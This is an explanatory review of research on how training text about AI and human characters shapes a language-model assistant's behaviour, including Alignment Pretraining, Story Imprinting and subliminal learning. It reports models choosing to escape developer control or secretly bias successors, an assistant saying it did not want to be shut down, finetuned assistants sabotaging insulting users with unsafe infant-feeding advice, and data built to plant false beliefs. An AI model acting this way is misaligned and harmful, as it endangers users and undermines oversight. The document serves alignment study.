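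Some experimental evidence suggests that violence influences viewers more when it seems justified. In 1963 Leonard Berkowitz and Edna Rawlings showed students a film in which a boxer takes a severe beating. They told some students that the boxer was a scoundrel, so that he seemed to deserve it, and described him more sympathetically to others. Among students whom an experimenter had insulted beforehand, those who thought the beating was deserved later rated the experimenter more harshly. The students did not copy the boxing, so the experiment suggests that seeing justified violence weakens people's restraint in general. It also helps to explain why an antihero might have more influence than an outright villain. An antihero's story usually includes excuses for his behaviour, which viewers can apply to their own.

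Similarity has the weakest support as a cause of copying. Krause and Rucker showed that it can draw people to a villain, but they measured only interest. The best evidence that imagining oneself as an aggressor affects behaviour is a 1972 experiment by Charles Turner and Berkowitz. They provoked male students, then showed them a boxing match and asked some to imagine being the winner and others the referee. The students who imagined being the winner, and who thought "hit" whenever he landed a punch, later gave the most electric shocks to the man who had provoked them. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers randomly assigned the students' perspectives. However, the experiment tested identification rather than similarity, and the winner of a boxing match is not a villain.

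A better experiment would show viewers versions of the same villain that differ in whether he shares their age or occupation, has a good excuse, and gets caught. It would then record both what viewers thought of him and what they did. If they copied a similar villain only when he escaped punishment, similarity would matter mainly because it led them to think they might escape too. That result would also be relevant to the fictional AI villains in language models' training text, which share the label "AI" with the Assistant but often lose in the end.

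## Training text that describes AI systems

People who dislike villains can avoid films about them, but a language model's training text is chosen by its developers. Unless they filter it, that text includes stories about killer robots, news about chatbots and arguments over whether AI will escape human control. Some researchers worry about a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a model learns from such text that AI systems are treacherous and then behaves treacherously because its developers have told it that it is an AI system.

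### Human conditions and their counterparts

In many of the human studies, people chose what to watch, which made it hard to separate cause from effect. With language models, researchers can avoid this problem by training similar models on different text. The text is then the likely cause of any large difference between the models.

In pretraining, a language model has to predict every word of a document, whoever is speaking. Words it predicts badly change it more than others, but it can't skip the words of a character who seems irrelevant. A character's similarity to the Assistant therefore can't affect learning by attracting attention, as it may in people.

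Bandura's distinction between learning a behaviour and performing it does apply to language models. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about what an AI should do in situations such as finding a way to copy itself to an outside server. Each question had two answers, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users would want. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told that it was a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. It had clearly learned how AI villains behave, much as the children who saw the adult punished had learned how to attack the doll.

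Language models also have a counterpart to group membership, though a shallow one. A girl learns that she is a girl over several years and from many people, whereas a language model gets the label "AI assistant" from its post-training and its system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation). A different prompt can give it a different label. Even so, a label can strongly affect a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. This resembles telling a boy that a toy is for boys, except that "Pangolin" names one assistant rather than a group.

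Human motives are harder to match in language models, because nobody has established that a model has self-esteem to protect or a wish to belong. The explanation based on norms does not depend on either motive, because a model could use the label "AI" to predict what an AI would do next.

Finally, a model can learn about a villain's punishment only from text that describes it. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the villain's words whether he wins or loses, so a defeat at the end doesn't undo that training. The ending might still affect what the model predicts an AI assistant would do. To test this, researchers would have to train models on stories that differ only in whether the AI is punished, and none of the experiments below did this.

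### Pretraining on good and bad examples of AI

Tice and colleagues compared language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Each trained on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). One model trained on ordinary web text with some higher-quality additions. For a second, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most documents about AI. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

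The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models and any that mentioned a robot along with a word like "dangerous". Comparing models trained with and without the filter therefore shows the effect of text about AI in general, not just text about villainous AI.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions like those the researchers gave GPT-5.2. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. An AI model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI risk, and 1,503 from a textbook on AI safety. For each question based on an article or podcast, the researchers generated thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar situation, made the good or the bad choice, and had reasons for rejecting the alternative. The documents included research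 papers, news stories, film summaries and science fiction. The researchers generated none for the textbook questions, which tested whether the effect extended to new situations.

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. They also trained some models that met the artificial documents only at the very end of pretraining. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer when the prompt said that it was an AI:

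| Training text | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
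| Unfiltered, good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Unfiltered, good examples at the end | 1% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

Good examples had a large effect, which extended to the textbook questions and mostly remained after post-training. Filtering helped much less. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because the filtered model had learned little about the dangers in the questions, whereas many of the good examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it.

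The results for bad examples are less clear. Before post-training, spreading them throughout the text raised misaligned choices on the article questions by only six points, from 45% to 51%, and had no effect on the textbook questions. Random answers would score 50%, so neither score shows a definite preference. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to choose an answer by its position in the list, which pulls a score towards 50%. Part of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models may therefore reflect this bias rather than bad examples on the web. Bad examples at the end gave scores of 74% and 68%, which are better evidence because they are well above chance.

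After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model and even the filtered one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. But bad examples at the end of training still left the finished model somewhat worse than the unfiltered one. Only the results for models trained on such descriptions late support the claim for which Marks and colleagues cite this study, that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign.

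The surprising result may also have been an accident of one training run. Each model cost about $35,000, so the researchers trained only one of each kind, and their error bars cover only differences in how they worded and ordered the questions. The models were too small for tests of acting over many steps, so the study measured which action they picked from a list.

Good examples gave limited protection. When the researchers trained their four main models further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The model trained on good examples resisted this no better than the others.

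### How much the label contributes

The study shows that text about AI can change what a model does when it is told it is an AI, but not that the label "AI" causes the change. A direct test would use documents in which human characters behave the same way, such as a manager who secretly picks a successor who will be loyal to her. Tice and colleagues did not include this test. If such documents had changed the models' choices just as much, the models would have learned what people and machines do in that situation, and the label would have had no additional effect.

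The added documents also closely matched the article questions. It is not surprising that a model picks the honest option when asked about designing a successor if it was trained on thousands of accounts of an AI doing so. The textbook questions are a better test, but they had the same format as the article questions and covered many of the same themes, such as deception and escaping human control.

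Another experiment suggests that this match mattered a great deal. The researchers added kind AI characters to out-of-copyright classic novels, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a loyal AI companion. Training on these stories reduced misaligned choices much less than training on the targeted documents did, even though the fiction contained more words. Evidently, it was not enough for the characters to be labelled as AIs and behave well. A story about Huckleberry Finn's loyal companion provides little information about what an AI does when it could escape its developers' control. Much of the text in fiction also describes scenery and other characters, which could explain part of the difference.

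Another variation replaced the virtuous AI character with a being known only by a placeholder symbol. When the prompt told the model that it was this being, it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model did. An invented label might therefore have much the same effect as the label "AI". But the researchers had also filtered this model's other training text, and filtering by itself reduced misaligned choices, so the stories may have contributed little.

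The researchers always told the models they were AIs when testing them before post-training. After post-training, they also tested them without any such statement. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer to the article questions, and includes three models from other developers:

| Model | No label in the prompt | "You are an AI assistant." |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 31% | 31% |
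| Unfiltered | 35% | 41% |
| Bad examples throughout | 27% | 27% |
| Good examples throughout | 13% | 12% |
| Llama-2 7B | 44% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 17% | 13% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 15% | 14% |

The first two rows fit a self-fulfilling prophecy. The label increased misaligned choices in the unfiltered model, which had trained on ordinary text about AI, but not in the filtered model, which had trained on very little of it. On the textbook questions, the increase was about ten points for the unfiltered model and one for the filtered model.

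The other rows fit it less well. The model with bad examples had trained on the same web text, yet the label made no difference to it. The label greatly reduced misaligned choices in Llama-2, perhaps because the words "AI assistant" were more strongly associated with the well-behaved Assistant in its post-training than with fictional villains. Even in the first column, all of these models effectively had a label, because post-training had taught them to reply as the Assistant and many questions mentioned developers or training, which would indicate that the model was an AI.

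### Changing the label on a partner

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the label more directly, using a version of Tajfel's minimal-group procedure. They put 64 agents, programs that use a language model to make decisions, into two groups. Agents divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options, and giving more to one recipient meant giving less to the other.

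When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group, as Tajfel's teenagers had. This favouritism disappeared when the researchers said that the other group was entirely human. If sharing the label "AI" made agents favour one another, the favouritism should have been strongest here, because one group was all AIs and the other all humans. Wang and colleagues think language models learn group favouritism from human writing, but also learn a norm of treating humans considerately, which overrides it.

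The experiment shows that changing a partner's label from "agent" to "human" can change how a model treats that partner, but it doesn't show whose behaviour a model copies. A test of copying would use training stories that were identical except for whether a character was an AI or a human. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### The persona selection account

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is one explanation of why text about AI might affect the Assistant. In this model, post-training refines the Assistant from characters learned in pretraining, so training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply. For example, models trained to slip security flaws into code later expressed a wish to harm people, presumably because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. This effect disappears if the user in the training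 examples asks for insecure code, since a helpful character would then provide it.

The label matters on this account because a model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so it should draw on what it has learned about AI characters, many of whom are bad examples. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text, and compare these to the role models that children learn from. The comparison is loose because the account requires only that the model treat the hero's behaviour as evidence of what the Assistant is like, not that it want to be like the hero, as a child may.

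In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found that internal patterns of activity connected with chatbots, such as Amazon's Alexa, often appeared when a model was talking to users. But other researchers found that a model's internal representation of the Assistant is also close to its representations of helpful, professional humans. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why people crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors". The label "AI" evidently doesn't restrict the Assistant to AI characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that stories without any AIs can also change its behaviour.

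The account fits the effect of good examples well. It explains less well why the model trained on bad examples throughout later behaved better than the unfiltered one. Perhaps the bad examples more clearly defined the character that post-training steered the model away from, but this explanation came after the result was known, and the account would have fitted the opposite result at least as well.

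### Follow-up experiments

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 follow-up with a more capable model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on 230,000 of their bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

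On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences than before. On most of the seven tests of behaviour in conversation, the good and bad documents had similar effects. The copy with good documents did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone, while the copy with bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On all seven tests, both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents. On tasks that gave the models chances to cheat or secretly break rules, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

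Simple imitation should have pushed the two copies in opposite directions. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made alignment more salient, so the model later learned good behaviour more easily. This might also explain why bad examples throughout pretraining had a surprising effect in the original study. But the third copy was trained without extra documents of any kind, so the experiment can't show that the benefit came from text about AI in particular.

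Documents about a particular model may influence that model more than documents about AIs in general. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing each model's specification, a written account of how developers want it to behave. Models given the same later training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

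However, a small amount of contrary training can undo such effects. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on models of up to 110 billion parameters, set in an invented world where a dispatcher chooses crews for trading voyages. One model trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the examples instead showed a dispatcher putting profit first. Both versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally well in conversation, so the contrary examples had changed the model's choices without removing its knowledge of the charter.

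Baines and colleagues also tested whether descriptions alone can teach a rule. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. The documents raised compliance with these two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the documents that showed the two rules in action with general descriptions of following them.

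## Which story characters a language model's Assistant copies

Tice and colleagues varied how AI characters in the training text behaved, but not how much those characters resembled the Assistant in other ways. *Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, is closer to the human experiments on similarity. For that study, researchers trained language models on stories about different kinds of people, then checked whose behaviour the Assistant copied.

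### Bees and crows

The researchers mainly used two models that already worked as assistants, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They finetuned these models, meaning they trained them further on a small set of new examples. In each example, a user asked for a story and the Assistant replied with a short one about two people.

In half of the stories, a friendly expert gives the other character good advice. In the rest, the character asked for help resents being asked and tries to get out of the conversation. Sometimes the person who wants help rules something out, such as using a particular set of data. The friendly expert then adds facts about bees to every reply, while the dismissive character starts talking about crows.

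The researchers chose pointless quirks so that they could tell whether the assistant had learned them from the stories. An assistant told not to suggest lasagne would hardly ever respond by bringing up bees, so if it does this after finetuning, it almost certainly learned it from the stories. One quirk might still be easier to learn than the other, so the researchers also trained copies of the model on stories with the quirks swapped, and averaged the results.

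In tests of the finetuned models, another AI model played a user who wanted help with everyday matters, such as planning a barbecue or feeding a puppy. After two exchanges, the user forbade something. A separate model judged whether the Assistant kept returning to bees or crows, and did not count a single passing mention.

Kimi-K2.6 adopted the helpful expert's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap was smallest, about 30% to 20%, when the rival was a polite person who asked for help instead of giving it. The other rivals were a sarcastic expert, a saboteur who confidently gave dangerous advice, and a peer who worked through the problem with the other person. In every comparison, the Assistant copied the helpful expert more often than the rival, which the researchers call the affinity effect. They found it again with different quirks (talking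 like a pirate or in Shakespearean English), and in GPT-4.1 with three of the rivals.

Swapping the quirks doesn't rule out the possibility that the model simply continued the more familiar pattern. By the time the user forbade something, the Assistant had already given two helpful replies, so the conversation looked much more like the helpful character's stories than the dismissive character's. To check this, the researchers also put the prohibition in the user's first message. The Assistant still favoured the helpful character's quirk, but showed either quirk less often. Its earlier replies may therefore strengthen the effect, but they don't fully explain it.

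### Changing who the Assistant is

A system prompt can reverse the preference. When the researchers told the finetuned models to be dismissive, the models showed the dismissive character's quirk more than the helpful character's. Telling them to be sarcastic had the same effect for the sarcastic character's quirk. Prompts based on the saboteur and the peer had weaker effects, and mostly made the helpful character's quirk less common.

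The models had evidently learned both quirks, and the prompt affected which one they showed. This resembles Bussey and Perry's Brisbane experiment, in which children remembered the choices of both sexes but mostly copied those of their own. In Bandura's terms, similarity affected performance more than learning.

The researchers also tested whether greater similarity leads to more copying. They wrote stories about an expert who was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French, and used system prompts to give the Assistant one, two or all three of these features. The more features the Assistant had, the more often it generally showed this character's quirk and the less often it showed the ordinary helpful character's. Numbered lists and French sentences are matters of style, so the result suggests that similarity in writing style also affects copying, though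 human readers might not regard sharing a writing style as being like a character.

The effect doesn't depend on post-training. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which had only been pretrained, directly on the stories. They then used sample dialogues to make it play either a helpful assistant or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. The helpful assistant favoured the helpful character's quirk, while Fred favoured the quirks of the dismissive and sarcastic characters. But similarity doesn't explain all of Fred's behaviour, since he also copied the helpful character more than the peer or the help-seeker.

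### Harmful advice and unspoken preferences

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the Assistant copies harmful behaviour, which worries developers more than a harmless quirk does. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and then starts giving subtly harmful advice. When a user insulted the finetuned Assistant, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. The finetuned Assistant never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite.

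Some of these cases may not have been sabotage, because an insulted assistant might drop its safe advice just to placate the user. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which the user insulted the Assistant for its dull writing and then asked it to choose between two options. One user, for example, had an eight-month-old son and asked whether to put banana or honey in the boy's oatmeal. Honey can give infants botulism. GPT-4.1 trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the unsafe option, while a version trained on 2,000 did so in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the question. So there is good evidence that stories can teach an assistant to sabotage people who insult it, but weaker evidence that 100 stories in 6,000 are enough.

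The Assistant can also pick up preferences that no character puts into words. The researchers wrote stories in which a helper gives good advice on both spreadsheets and emotional problems, but the narration hints at which the helper prefers. One helper's fingertips rest on the spreadsheet like a pianist's on the keys, while another's stop in mid-air when someone mentions a formula. Two AI models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any in which the narration named the preference. They then asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between tasks:

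| Finetuning stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No hint of a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets and dislike emotional support | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets and like emotional support | 16% | 32% |

The stories contained no statements of preference for the model to copy, so it must have linked the body language to a liking for the task and then expressed that liking in a new way. The preference for spreadsheets also extended to logic puzzles, which did not appear in the stories, but the dislike hardly extended to them.

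### Yale sweatshirts

Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways, including how much they say. The researchers controlled for such differences better in an experiment on universities. They wrote stories in which a helper has something like a university sweatshirt or mug, leaving the university's name blank. They later filled in either an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. The helpers mentioned otters or octopuses when the other person was confused. Two sets of training stories were identical except that the universities paired with the two animals were swapped.

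After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' quirk in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' quirk in 21.7%. In Kaufman and Libby's voting experiment, some readers attended the same university as the character, but the Assistant has never attended one. If similarity explains the result, the model must represent the Assistant as similar to people from elite universities, although nobody appears to have trained it to do so. The researchers note that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have studied.

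The size of the effect varied a lot. The table shows the gap between elite and other helpers, in percentage points, when the researchers changed the animals and the amount of narration:

| Animals | Less narration | More narration |
|---|---|---|
| Otters and octopuses | 22 | 28 |
| Dolphins and elephants | 25 | 3 |
| Bees and crows | 14 | 6 |

Kimi-K2.6 showed a large gap in two training set-ups (44.7% against 13.0% in one of them) but almost none in a third (26.5% against 23.3%), in which each training step changed the model more. The researchers found a large difference with that larger step size when they compared helpful and dismissive characters. A character's helpfulness therefore seems to be a more reliable influence than a university's name.

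The universities affected opinions as well. In another set of stories, one character argues either for giving priority to future generations or for giving it to people alive today. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 for its views and had it choose between charities:

| Finetuning stories | Answers favouring future generations | Chose the charity focused on the future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 16% |
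| Universities assigned at random | 28% | 69% |
| Elite characters defend future generations | 55% | 72% |
| Elite characters defend people alive today | 21% | 45% |

The model moved towards whichever side the elite characters took. But for the charities, the stories themselves had a larger effect than the characters' universities. Even when universities were assigned at random and the stories supported both sides equally often, the model became four times as likely to choose the charity focused on the future. Perhaps the arguments for future generations were less familiar to the model, or better written.

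### Is an AI character more influential than a human one?

These results show that a character doesn't need the label "AI" to influence the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* also tested whether the label adds to a character's influence. In preliminary experiments, the Assistant did not adopt significantly more from stories about AIs than from stories about humans. The paper concludes that how a character behaves matters more than whether it is an AI or a human.

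This is the most direct evidence available on whether the shared label matters, and it counts against the idea that the Assistant learns mainly from characters called AIs. But the experiments may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and readers can't check because the researchers published no figures.

An experiment's design could also affect the result. Children's preference for their own sex was much clearer when they saw boys and girls make different choices. A language model might likewise ignore whether a character is an AI unless the AIs and humans in its training stories behave differently. To test this, researchers could adapt the university experiment by writing dialogues between a user and a helper, describing the helper as an AI in some and as a person typing replies in others, and giving the two kinds of helper different quirks.

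A study of how a model recognises its own writing also suggests that the Assistant isn't especially similar to machines. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B summarise news articles in the style of 22 characters, then asked the model in its normal role whether it had written each summary. The characters it treated as most like the Assistant included a robot, but also a librarian, a professor and a teenager.

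### Three explanations

*Story Imprinting* attributes its results to similarity between the model's internal states. As a model reads, it builds up a pattern of internal activity that represents the situation so far. Finetuning teaches it to talk about bees when that pattern represents a helpful expert who has just been forbidden something. If an ordinary chat produces a similar enough pattern, the model talks about bees there too. A dismissive character produces a pattern less like the one in the chat, so its quirk transfers less.

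The researchers did not measure the internal patterns this explanation depends on, and until someone does, "similar" may just mean "whatever transfers". G. offers one possible measure, the distance between a character's internal activity and the Assistant's. When playing the Assistant, Llama claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89, but the pirate's with only 0.05. The greater the distance, the less often it claimed a character's writing (r = −0.88). Researchers could measure these distances first, predict which characters the Assistant will copy, and then train the model to test the prediction. The method might not work for other personas. When Llama was playing one of the 22 characters instead of the Assistant, distance was a much weaker predictor of whose writing it claimed (r = −0.26 on average).

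Another explanation is persona inference, the idea from the persona selection account that a model treats its training text as evidence about the Assistant's character. However, a story in which Alex helps John is not direct evidence about the Assistant, and no familiar type of person talks about bees whenever someone says "don't". The models also remained able to show both quirks instead of adopting a single character.

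A looser version of persona inference fits better. The model may learn from the stories that helpful people mention bees in certain situations, and then apply this to the Assistant because the Assistant is helpful. Perry and Bussey's account of same-sex imitation is similar. But the looser version makes nearly the same predictions as the explanation based on internal states, so the experiments can't distinguish between them.

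A third possible explanation for the university results is that models defer to prestige. They might copy people from Yale because of Yale's reputation, much as children in a 1963 study copied the adult who controlled the toys.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence against this in *Believe It or Not*. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model adopted the claim about as much whether the people and institutions in the documents were well known, invented or absent. Replacing technical terms with everyday language reduced its belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so credibility may not have been the reason.

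Models do respond to the credibility of sources in a prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models followed a source's false claims more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate in the past. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models also favoured the more credible source when two sources in a prompt disagreed. Training may work differently. Another possible explanation is that all of Slocum and colleagues' documents supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between sources. Prestige could matter more in the university stories, where elite and other characters behaved differently or disagreed. Slocum and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues which suggests that models can learn during training to trust sources that look reliable.

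Researchers could help separate similarity from prestige by using a system prompt to tell the finetuned Assistant that it had graduated from Wichita State. If similarity explains the university effect, the Assistant should switch to the quirk of the less prestigious helpers, as it switched to the dismissive character's quirk when told to be dismissive. If prestige explains the effect, the Assistant should keep copying the people from Yale.

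### From artificial stories to real training text

Developers can't assume that ordinary fiction has effects this large. The stories in these experiments had almost no plot, and thousands of them repeated the same pattern. The university stories mentioned the helper's university about five times each on average, which would be strange in a real short story. In most of the experiments, the researchers also trained finished assistants only on these stories, while real training text mixes stories with many other kinds of text.

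The models still learned simple quirks from the stories when the researchers mixed in ordinary chats. But when they mixed in text more like pretraining data, the difference between rival characters became much weaker in the model that had only been pretrained. A character who appears in one novel among billions of documents presumably has far less influence than one who appears in half of a small training set.

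There is some evidence that stories about humans influence assistants in normal training. *Story Imprinting* describes a 2023 study in which Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated which pretraining documents most affected a model's answers. When the Assistant said that it did not want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. Like the Assistant, the person faced a threat to their existence, though not from being shut down.

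### When the models themselves are alike

A language model can also acquire a trait from text that contains no characters. Cloud and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Nature* and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an example in which researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They then finetune another model, the student, on those numbers. The student often starts naming owls when asked about animals, although the numbers it was finetuned on never mention them.

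The relevant similarity is between the teacher and the student, which start as copies of the same model. Suppose one parameter affects both how often a model mentions owls and how often it writes the number 7. Training the teacher to mention owls more often changes this parameter, so the teacher also writes more 7s. Training the student to write more 7s then changes the same parameter in the student, so it mentions owls more often. In an unrelated model, the parameters that affect 7s may not affect mentions of owls. Real models have billions of parameters and the links are much weaker, but Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, training a student on the output of a teacher that started from the same model moves the student towards the teacher.

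A shared starting point makes a large difference but isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models that differed in their initial parameters, in the order of their pretraining text, or in both. They compared each student with control students, which had trained on numbers from a model without the preference:

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students |
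|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order of text | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. Tang and colleagues also found that part of the hidden signal is how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order, and in these models the replacements still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference.

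The student doesn't always acquire exactly the teacher's trait. In one example from *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), the teacher's favourite colour was emerald, but the student's preference for green increased more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of the paper's 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite.

In the spreadsheet experiment, Kimi-K2.6 might have picked up the preference through subliminal learning, from hidden patterns in the wording rather than from the characters' body language. The researchers had told an earlier version of Kimi to suggest that the helper liked or disliked the task when it wrote the narration, much as the owl teacher was told to love owls before it wrote numbers. But the researchers also trained GPT-4.1, an unrelated model, on the same stories. It chose spreadsheets 67% of the time when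 the helper seemed to like them and 19% when the helper seemed to dislike them. This doesn't completely rule out a hidden signal, because other researchers have found that preferences can pass between unrelated models through ordinary prose. Body language is still the simpler explanation, because both models could read it.
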